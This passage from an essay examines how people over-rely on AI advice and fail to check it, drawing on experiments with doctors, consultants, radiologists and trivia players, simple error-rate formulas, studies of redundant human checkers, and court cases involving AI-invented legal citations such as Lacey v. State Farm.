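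Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Those with unaltered advice listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, including the three for which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the misled doctors would have scored about 62% on the other three by either measure.

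The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. In a sister trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors in Pakistan with similar training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. Even the misled doctors in the first trial scored far above 42.6%, but this comparison is rough. Doctors using AI scored 84.9% in the first trial and 71.4% in the sister trial, which suggests that the scores are not directly comparable. There is better evidence of a loss in a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. In that study, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

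In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The doctors answered each question unaided, then saw the response of CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and cites them, and could revise their answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

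Whether the doctors changed their minds depended heavily on the citations. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and Chanda and colleagues compared what the doctors did next.

| Did the doctor think a citation supported CORA? | Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |
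| No | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The doctors had good reason to rely on citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. But relying on citations also led them to abandon a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. These doctors had read and weighed the sources, so their behavior is closer to reasonable trust that happened to fail than to "surrender". The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the doctors' own judgments determined which row a case fell into, so something else about those cases may explain part of the difference.

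Experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

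### Losing the option of "I don't know"

People working alone can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 participants to test whether AI advice changes how often people do this. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the researchers chose an AI model that got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always say that they didn't know. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

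| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Confidence (out of 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

In transactive memory terms, the AI turned missing items into false ones, which are harder to notice. Comparing only right and wrong answers would overlook this kind of harm. The effect was just as strong in another experiment that showed the AI's answer without anyone asking for it, as many search engines do.

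Trusting the chatbot may have been reasonable at first, because most chatbots are right about films far more often than this one was. Several newer models that Marcoccia and colleagues tried were often right about these details, though all of them failed on the hardest question. But when money was at stake, participants asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly, even though the advice was the same. At least some of their reliance was evidently avoidable.

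### Consultants and a task beyond the model

The best-known case of professionals doing worse with AI is a few years old. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. This is the journal version, but D^3's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) dates the working paper to September 2023.

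On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more work, did it 25.1% faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 would get wrong, which required consultants to combine figures from a spreadsheet with comments from interviews. Consultants without AI solved it 84.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% for the two groups with AI, according to the summary in Business Data Solutions' *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026). This is a clearer loss than the one in the puzzle experiments, because most of these consultants would have been right without help. They were also working in their own field.

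Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI can do a "jagged frontier" because it doesn't match what people find difficult. The boundary has moved a long way since 2023. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three models much newer than GPT-4 averaged 0.82 out of 1 on questions that required analysing financial information and 0.90 on those that required developing marketing plans. A current model would probably solve the consultants' case.

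AI still makes mistakes in spreadsheets, though. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests that professionals had written about realistic workbooks. An attempt passed only if it met all of the request's criteria, about 11 on average. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and the median was 19.3%. Most of the work could still have been good, since a model that met each of 11 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of its attempts. A manager might then receive a workbook that is correct except for one figure, and one wrong figure is harder to spot than a wrong conclusion.

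### How many errors get through

A better AI makes fewer mistakes, but it also gives its users less reason to check. A simple formula shows how the two effects combine:

accepted errors = (1 − a) × (1 − v × d)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *v* is the chance that the user checks an answer, and *d* is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. The first bracket is the share of answers that are wrong. The user catches a share *v × d* of these wrong answers, so the second bracket is the share the user misses.

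Suppose an office uses an AI that is right 95% of the time, and staff check 30% of its answers. Then the office switches to one that is right 99% of the time, and staff relax and check only 5%. In both cases, checking a wrong answer reveals the error 60% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| For every 10,000 answers | Earlier AI | Later AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 500 | 100 |
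| Wrong answers that staff check | 150 | 5 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 3 |
| Errors accepted | 410 (4.1%) | 97 (0.97%) |
| Share of errors caught | 18% | 3% |

The office is much better off, since it accepts fewer than a quarter as many errors, but its staff now catch only 3% of the AI's errors, compared with 18% before. Their relaxed attitude makes some sense, because they now have to check 167 answers to find an error, compared with 33 with the earlier AI.

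The same formula shows when a more accurate AI can make results worse. If staff stopped checking altogether, the new AI would have to be more than 95.9% accurate to beat the earlier arrangement. An upgrade from 95% to 95.5% that led everyone to stop checking would raise accepted errors from 4.1% to 4.5%. Even with the 99% AI, the office would lose more in total despite making fewer mistakes if it trusted the AI with bigger decisions and each accepted error caused more than about 4.2 times as much loss as before.

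The formula assumes that people check answers at random, but Ben would probably check a sum of money sooner than a definition. Users who check the answers most likely to be wrong catch more errors than the formula predicts. How many more depends on how well they can identify those answers, and participants in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could barely do so from the AI's explanations.

### Whether rare errors are harder to notice

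The office example keeps *d* at 60% whether errors are rare or common, but *d* may be lower when errors are rare. In visual search, people are more likely to miss a target when targets seldom appear, as a baggage screener might miss a knife after thousands of harmless bags. This lowers *d*, because the screener does look at the bag. People also tend to monitor a system less closely when it has been reliable, which automation researchers call "complacency", and this mainly lowers *v*.

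Unlike a knife, however, a wrong renewal date from an AI can't be recognized by its appearance, so Ben can find the error only by comparing the date with something else. If he makes that comparison, it might work equally well however rare errors are. In the experiments with planted errors, the AI was wrong on about half the puzzles, on half the cases of the misled doctors in Pakistan and on 12 of 40 mammograms, so they don't show what people do with an AI that is wrong once in a hundred answers.

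*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the AI was right. In the first experiment, 123 students answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. For each student, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the student learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the model disagreed with every student.

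When the AI's fifth answer was false, 96% of students adopted it if the AI had been right in all four earlier conversations, compared with 71% if its record was mixed. A good record therefore seems to make a later error more convincing. But the two groups had only 24 and 21 students, and the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about.

Feedback mattered more than the AI's record. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback followed a helpful AI 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Students who received no feedback followed the helpful AI 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. People who never learn whether an answer was right can therefore miss even errors that happen every time, so making errors rarer could hardly make them harder to notice. Rarity should matter most when users do find out, because they learn to stop checking after a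 long run of good results.

Reliance also started high and fell only when students saw evidence of mistakes. This differs a little from the usual account of complacency, in which people start out watchful and gradually relax. Users of a reliable AI may never have been watchful. They may also be less watchful than with a person, since participants in another of these experiments followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

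A drop in *d* would make little difference to the office with the 99% AI. Even if its few checks found nothing, accepted errors would rise only from 0.97% to 1%. A drop would matter more to an organisation that relies on human review to catch the last few mistakes, such as a hospital that uses AI because a doctor will look over the result. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that human reviewers are not always as effective and consistent as such arrangements require.

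### Rejecting advice that was right

Checking more is not free of risk either, because people also reject correct answers. The formula leaves this out, but we can add it:

total errors = (1 − a) × (1 − v × d) + a × r

The new term *r* is the chance that the user replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The formula also assumes that users who catch an error find the right answer. With the 99% AI, an *r* of 1% would add 0.99 percentage points to the total, slightly more than all the errors the staff accept.

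Experiments disagree about whether people make more errors by accepting an AI's wrong answers or by rejecting its correct ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from a law-school entrance test with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. In the condition where they did best, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. At those rates, they would accept about 21 wrong answers and reject about 6 correct ones for every 100 questions.

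In other experiments, people missed the AI's right answers more often than they were misled by its wrong ones. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one at most 17 times, but failed to adopt its right answer 61 times when their own was wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 23 experienced trivia players, who competed in teams with AI systems of their choice. Each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of cases.

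These differences may arise partly because an AI that is right more often gives people more correct advice to reject and less wrong advice to accept. The dermatologists and trivia players were also experienced and had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. People may hold on to an answer they have already given, which protects them from wrong advice but also leads them to reject correct advice.

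Agreement can strengthen this attachment. When a trivia team's wrong answer matched that of one of its AI systems, the team failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The players treated the match as support for their answer. When humans and AI disagreed, the systems' stated confidence barely helped to show who was right. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses a related mistake mathematically. If an AI draws on the same evidence as its user, its agreement adds little, and a user who counts it as independent confirmation becomes too confident. In that model, a person who combines the evidence perfectly never does worse with an AI than without one, but someone who combines it badly may do worse than they would alone, or worse than the AI would.

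Doctors have also gained less from AI than they could have. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 American doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% for doctors with access and 74% for those without, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access. Some doctors may not have asked the model for the answer that would have helped them, so rejected advice may not explain the whole gap. The later trial in Pakistan found a much bigger benefit for doctors trained to use AI, but the model alone still scored 11.5 points higher than they did.

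Results like these have led some doctors to question whether a human should make the final decision. According to Medical Economics, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026 argued that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also does better than the two together. People can add more when neither is consistently better. In the study of court paperwork, reviewers with AI generally did better than either reviewers or AI alone, and they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad advice. The trivia teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where both they and their AI systems had started out wrong.

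## How responsibility for checking is handed over without being assigned

In most experiments on overreliance, one person sees the AI's answer and decides alone what to do with it. At work, an answer often passes through several people before anyone depends on it. Each of them could check it but may think that someone else already has.

### Knowing and checking

Responsibility for knowing is the duty to know the details of a subject and supply them when asked. Verification responsibility is the duty to check an item before others rely on it. When Ana takes on the insurance, she agrees to know about it, but she and Ben don't discuss who will check what she says.

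Ben used to open the insurer's letters, so he would probably have noticed if Ana had the renewal date wrong. Now that she handles the insurance, he leaves the letters for her. He no longer checks her work, although neither of them decided that he should stop. Ana may still assume he would notice a serious mistake.

People tend to notice when responsibility for knowing something passes from one person to another, because they have to work out whom to ask. If nobody has taken it on, they find out as soon as a question goes unanswered. They get no such signal when nobody is checking, because a correct answer looks the same whether or not anyone checked it. A couple can therefore go for years without discovering that neither of them checks anything, and each correct answer makes the arrangement look sound.

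Ana and Ben once lost track of a travel deadline because each thought it belonged to the other's subject. Checking is even easier to overlook this way because it isn't a subject. Ben's directory has an entry for insurance, but probably none for "making sure that Ana is right about insurance".

### How the duty moves

Users may assume that somebody has already checked a confident answer. Among people, precise detail is fairly good evidence of care. If Ana says that the policy expires on 14 March and that the date is on page two, she has probably looked at the letter. A language model can produce a date, a page number and a quotation without consulting any document, so these details can make an answer look checked when it wasn't.

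In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service, the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". Someone who searches the web for a case may not think of this as consulting an AI, and so has less reason to be wary.

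A product's reputation can create the same impression. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes a case in which a lawyer used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions probably do better, but a lawyer who thinks of such a tool as a law library may expect a rate near zero.

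When someone passes on a chatbot's answer, the recipient may assume that the sender checked it. Suppose Ben asks the chatbot about rental cars and then writes to Ana, "The policy covers rental cars." Ana assumes he has read the policy. Ben may have sent it to her partly because she knows about insurance and would spot a mistake. Both have a sensible reason not to check, and nothing in the message shows that the answer came from a chatbot.

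Developers, meanwhile, return the duty of checking to the user, commonly through a notice in the chatbot that the AI can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This at least assigns the duty explicitly, and a developer can fairly argue that only the user knows how much depends on an answer. But the same notice appears with every answer, so it doesn't help Ben decide which ones to doubt. The notice also isn't included when he copies an answer into an email, so Ana, who reads only the email, doesn't see the warning or the instruction to check.

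For *Cognitive Offloading in Human-GenAI Collaboration*, Xu, Xue and Tarafdar (2026) interviewed 45 working professionals at an American public university. They propose that people who hand more of their thinking to generative AI accept its output less critically, and then make less effort to compensate for its errors. The interviews are suggestive evidence of this process, but they can't show how often it happens.

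### Nine wrong citations and two law firms

A lawsuit in Los Angeles shows this handover in unusual detail because the lawyers had to explain under oath what each of them had done. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over its handling of a claim. The federal court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. He had to decide whether State Farm could withhold some internal documents.

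In April 2025, Lacey's lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, sent Wilner a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. Wilner wrote in his sanctions order that about nine were wrong in some way and at least two of the cases did not exist (C.D. Cal., 2025). The order and the lawyers' statements show how the citations reached him.

| Who handled the citations | What they did | What they assumed |
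|---|---|---|
| Senior partner, Ellis George | Made an outline partly with AI and emailed it without mentioning this; his firm later filed the brief | Somebody had checked the citations before filing |
| Associate, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft, and checked the cases he had found himself but not those in the outline | The outline's citations were accurate and already checked |
| Partner, K&L Gates | Commented on the draft's general argument | The citations were sound, and the other firm would check them before filing |

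The associate looked up the cases he had found on Westlaw, a legal database, but not the ones from his senior colleague. This would have been a sensible way to save time if the colleague had found those cases by reading them. But they came partly from CoCounsel, Google Gemini and Westlaw's AI tool, so the associate left the riskier citations unchecked. If the outline had marked where each case came from, he might have checked his colleague's cases instead.

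The firms did assign one task explicitly. The day before the deadline, the Ellis George partner told the others that his firm would finalise and file the brief. The K&L Gates partner presumed that finalising included a citation check, but did not confirm this. At Ellis George, the senior partner assumed that the check had already taken place. The firms could agree on who was finalising the brief without realising that they had different ideas of what that involved.

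To guard against this kind of error, K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI legal research tools until they had completed training. Its lawyers said they had used no AI on the brief. The policy covered their own use of AI tools but not material another firm emailed to them.

Wilner was the first person known to have looked up the false citations. The brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, so he went to read the cases. One quotation was not in the opinion cited for it, and he couldn't find another cited case at all. He emailed the lawyers, and about two hours later they sent a new version that had dealt with those two problems but still contained about half a dozen errors from the AI research. In effect, the lawyers had treated Wilner's spot check as a complete one. The K&L Gates partner later said he had been confident that the problem was limited to what the court had identified.

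Wilner then ordered them to explain themselves and review every citation. Three days later they had found the rest of the errors. They already had the skill and the databases to do this before filing. In terms of the accepted-error formula, a check was very likely to find a wrong citation, but the chance that anyone would check before filing was close to zero.

Wilner refused to consider the briefs, denied Lacey any further access to the disputed documents and ordered the two firms to pay the defence $31,100. He did not penalise any lawyer individually, and called the affair a "collective debacle". He also wrote that the false cases had almost ended up in a judicial order.

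US law had already assigned the duty. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. The Ellis George partner who signed the brief accepted blame "whether cite-checking was my responsibility or not". The rule determines who must answer for a false citation, but a team still has to decide who will look up the cases.

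The lawyers wrote their statements while facing penalties, so they had a motive to describe the errors as an honest misunderstanding. But Wilner believed them, and they had also handed over the AI-generated outline. A single case can't show how often teams fail this way.

### When the institution is supposed to be the checker

Courts have also issued false material. In July 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including false quotations. The judges later told Senator Chuck Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT on one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search service, on the other. Both drafts went out before the judges' staff had finished their usual review.

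The judges' offices had an established procedure for checking drafts, but their staff released the drafts without completing it. Lacey's lawyers, by contrast, had no shared procedure, and each thought somebody else had done the checking. A named checker would have helped Lacey's team more than it would have helped the judges, who needed a way to stop an unchecked draft from leaving the office. Readers of the judges' orders also had less reason to be on guard, since people expect a judge's order to state the law correctly. The parties' lawyers caught the errors because they knew the cases and had a strong reason to read closely.

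Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, so the database omits false citations that nobody noticed. Many entries record a warning rather than a penalty.

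New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the unfinished fourth quarter. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and does not consider hallucinations a major problem in the courts.

This fall does not show that lawyers are checking more. If AI invents fewer cases, fewer will reach court even if lawyers check less than before. Invented cases are also among the easiest errors to detect, because a search for one finds nothing, whereas someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misdescribes it. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes AI mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client, and a database of invented material would miss many of those arguments.

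Most of the cases also involve no handover between colleagues, because the people in them were representing themselves. Of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill counted in October 2026, 885 were of this kind and 587 involved lawyers. The cases involving lawyers had become more common, with 361 in 2026 by mid-October compared with 207 in all of 2025. The database doesn't record how many of the lawyers worked in teams.

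### What a second checker adds

Organisations often respond to the risk of error by adding a second check. If two people check independently, the share of errors that gets past both is:

missed errors = (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

Here *c₁* and *c₂* are the shares of errors that each person catches. If each catches half, the second finds half of what the first missed, and 25% of errors get through. But each may check less carefully because the other is also checking. If both catch only 20%, 64% of errors get through (0.8 × 0.8), which is more than the 50% that a single careful checker would miss.

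| Checkers | Share of errors each catches | Share of errors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| One careful | 50% | 50% |
| Two careful | 50% | 25% |
| One careful, one relaxed | 50% and 20% | 40% |
| Two relaxed | 20% | 64% |
| Three relaxed | 20% | 51% |
| Four relaxed | 20% | 41% |

Three relaxed checkers still do slightly worse than a careful one. Two equally relaxed checkers match a careful one only if each catches about 29% of errors, so the pair loses its advantage once each person's performance falls by a little over two fifths. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) uses an economic model to make a similar argument, that adding people can make a system less reliable because each relies on the others.

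The calculation also assumes that one person's misses are unrelated to the other's. Suppose instead that half the errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and the other half are so subtle that no one does. Each person still catches half the errors, but two people together also miss half, so the second check adds nothing even if both check as carefully as they would alone.

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a task in a group than they would alone. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which people monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the team's performance to count, made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. As a result, the pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback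 on their own performance, each monitored about as well as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

The size of that loss is a little puzzling. If partners missed failures independently, a 25% drop would cancel the benefit of having a partner only when people working alone already found about 89% of the failures. If they found fewer, either partners tended to miss the same failures or the experiments were too small to show any remaining advantage.

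Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied checks that people make one after the other, as when a second nurse recalculates a dose. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants checked the quality of chemicals in a simulated plant while doing two other tasks. If they couldn't see their partner's results, they worked as hard as people on their own. But if they came second and could see that the first person was highly reliable, they checked much less. They did not put the saved effort into the task that was theirs alone. Even so, the pairs found more defects than single checkers.

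Cymek then tested whether this also happens when people have nothing else to do. In two experiments, participants searched cloudy images for rare target letters, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. When partners couldn't see each other's marks, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%. Two people working independently at the solo rate would be expected to find about 64% between them, so being in a pair did not make people search less well.

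When the second person could see the first person's marks, the results were more mixed. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Cymek kept the marks correct for most of the experiment and then removed them, which left nine targets unmarked. Pairs found 6.1 of these on average, and people working alone found 3.2. The first inspectors may have worked harder because they knew someone would see their results.

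On this evidence, double checks usually help, but less than the simple calculation predicts. None of these experiments found pairs doing worse than one person, so the 64% in the example is a possible result rather than a typical one. People relaxed their checking most when they shared responsibility without individual feedback, or when they could see the work of a partner who was nearly always right. Someone checking a good AI's answers is in much the same position as the second inspector.

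### Checking after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first human inspector with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone. The others saw marks on the defects and believed that a robotic arm called Panda had made them during an earlier inspection. The researchers had actually placed the marks themselves, marking every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment but leaving out five in the last quarter.

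Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while students working alone found 4.2. The difference seems significant only on a one-tailed test, and it is based on five defects, so its size is very uncertain.

Suppose, though, that the averages are right. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students who checked after it missed an average of 1.7 of the remaining five. If they had been as attentive as the students working alone, they would have missed about 0.8, so relaxing roughly doubled the number of missed defects. But students working alone found only about 80% of defects, which means they would have missed about 19 of the 96. The robot and a less attentive student together did far better than an attentive student alone. As in the office that switched to a more accurate AI, good overall results could make weaker checking hard to notice.

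### What people report and what they do

The knowledge workers whom Meske and colleagues interviewed said they checked the AI's answers, but the researchers did not observe them doing so. A larger survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), also relies on self-report. In it, 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. They reported less critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more when they were confident in their own ability. They also said their effort shifted from gathering information to verifying it.

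These answers are evidence that people notice some difference in how hard they think. They don't show that confidence in AI caused the difference, since people may trust the AI most on easy tasks that need little thought. Like the answers from the students Akgun and Toker surveyed, they can't show how thorough any checking was.

In the robot experiment, students who came after the robot said that they had put a lot of effort into the search, had done a very good job and felt responsible for it. Students who worked alone said the same. Participants could see only a small part of each board clearly at a time, so the computer could record where they looked and for how long, and the two groups did not differ reliably on either measure. They differed only in their results on the five planted omissions.

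Cymek and colleagues think that the students continued to look at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite a study by Sarter and colleagues in which most pilots looked at the display that showed what the autopilot was doing but did not notice that its setting was wrong for that stage of the flight. A log showing that somebody opened a document, scrolled to the end and clicked "approved" is therefore weak evidence that they checked it, though they may sincerely believe that they did.

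People's reports still have some value, however. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, inspectors rated how strongly they agreed that they had worked as hard as they would have alone. Second inspectors averaged 5.2 out of seven and first inspectors 6.1, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People may be better at judging whether they are leaving something to a partner than whether they have left too much.

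### When it is rational not to check

So far, failing to check may sound like laziness. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ana has good reasons for what she believes about the policy.
2. Ben does not have those reasons, and might not understand them if he did.
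3. Ben has good reasons to believe that Ana has good reasons.
4. Ben therefore has good reasons to believe what she tells him.

If Ben relied only on evidence he could assess himself, he would hold fewer true beliefs and probably more false ones. Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence alone.

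The associate in Lacey's case seems to have reasoned this way. He had worked at Ellis George, knew its standards and had good reason to think the senior partner could back up his citations. But the partner had little more than the output of AI tools to support some of them, so the first step of the argument was false. A colleague's record is evidence of competence, but it doesn't show whether the colleague used that competence on a particular citation.

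Hardwig's argument also applies best where people can't do the checking themselves. Ben can't evaluate an expert's reading of insurance law without studying the subject, but he can compare a renewal date with the insurer's letter in a minute. Likewise, the associate could have looked up the outline's cases just as he had looked up his own. People have a good reason, on Hardwig's argument, to leave knowledge of a subject to someone else, but a much weaker reason to skip a quick check they can do themselves.

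It is less clear whether a chatbot can take Ana's place in the argument, since philosophers may doubt that it has reasons for what it tells Ben. Ben may not need it to have reasons, since he can rely on a thermometer simply because thermometers are generally accurate. Similarly, if the chatbot is right about insurance 95% of the time, he has good reason to expect its next answer to be right. But that general accuracy gives him no reason to think anyone has checked the answer.

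C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) helps explain why people so rarely notice that they have stopped checking. For Nguyen, to trust something is to be disposed not to question it, so we can trust objects as well as people. A climber who trusts a rope doesn't keep asking whether it will hold, and is free to think about the climb. We need this attitude because nobody could function while questioning everything they depend on.

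If Nguyen is right, a person who trusts a partner's answer usually doesn't decide to skip the check, because checking doesn't occur to them. The lawyers' behavior fits this account well. The K&L Gates partner wrote that he "did not doubt the accuracy" of the outline's citations, and remained confident in the others even after Wilner had found two false ones.

Other evidence does not fit Nguyen's account as well. The workers who use AI every day and say they still check its answers appear to depend on it while questioning it. Nguyen could reply that they rely on the AI without fully trusting it. The robot experiment is harder to explain. The researchers had told the students to look for the robot's mistakes, and the students searched almost every board from edge to edge, yet they still seem to have trusted the robot. An unquestioning attitude may therefore persist even when people are told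 to check and appear to do so.

### Whether a machine can owe anyone a check

AI can carry out checks, such as searching a legal database for every case in a brief and reporting the ones it can't find, perhaps more reliably than a tired associate. It is less clear whether AI can take over the duty to check because, as with the duty to remember, nobody can hold the machine itself to account.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case of invented citations, a New York judge fined two lawyers in 2023 over court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT had said yes, so he was relying on the source of the error to check for it. A current assistant could search for the case and would be more likely to find the problem, but the court would still hold the lawyer responsible if the assistant missed it.

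Accountability matters partly because it changes how people behave. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, participants who expected individual feedback didn't reduce their monitoring. Telling a chatbot that someone will review its work might change its answer, but the chatbot has no job, licence or reputation to lose. Fear of losing customers or being sued can lead developers to make more reliable products, but this pressure applies to the product as a whole and gives nobody a reason to look up Ben's renewal date.

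But accountability isn't enough to make people check. Lacey's lawyers didn't, even though they had licences and reputations to lose and the senior partner had read his state bar's guidance on AI before he sent the outline. People can also rely on a partner they can't blame. Ben sleeps soundly because he has a smoke alarm, although it would make no sense to blame the alarm if it failed.

The alarm can take over the watch because people have accepted responsibility for it. Its manufacturer has tested it and states what it detects, and someone in the household has to replace the battery. An AI system could take over a check on similar terms if its developer or Ben's employer had measured how many errors it misses and accepted responsibility for them. The usual notice beneath a chatbot instead makes Ben responsible for checking. If he leaves the check to the chatbot anyway, he is still responsible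 for it, and Ana, reading his email, may reasonably believe that he

did it himself.

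## How an accepted error spreads

Suppose the chatbot was wrong, and Ben's policy doesn't cover rental cars. Ben and Ana now share a false belief. A month later, Ben remembers the claim but not where he got it. He mentions it to a colleague with the same insurer, and she repeats it on a forum for drivers. Before a trip, Ana searches the web to check the claim, finds the post, and mistakes it for a second opinion.

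| Step | In Ben's case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The error enters memory | Ben remembers that the policy covers rental cars | Experiments |
| It loses its source mark | He forgets that a chatbot told him | Experiments, mostly on ideas and texts, not on factual errors |
| Someone passes it on as their own knowledge | He tells a colleague that rental cars are covered | Incidents, such as the false citations in Lacey's case |
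| It returns as apparent confirmation | Ana counts the colleague's post as a second source | Conjecture, supported by experiments on similar loops |

Researchers have studied these steps separately, so their results can't show how many errors pass through all of them. Most errors probably don't, because people forget much of what they read and never mention most of the rest.

### Into the user's memory

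A false item can enter a person's memory through a record they trust. Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*. Students heard lists of roughly twenty unrelated words and typed them into a file. After each list, the researchers switched off the screen for thirty seconds while the students counted backwards by sevens. The students could then use the file to report what they had heard. The file was accurate for the first three lists, but on the fourth, the researchers added a word while the screen was off.

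| Experiment | Students | Accepted the added word with the file open | Picked it out when told there might be one | "Remembered" it with the file closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 100% wrote it down | 53% if it was first in the list, 28% if in the middle | Not tested |
| 2 | 40 | 100% wrote it down | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 120 | 77% if first, 78% if in the middle | 27% if first, 18% if in the middle | 48% |

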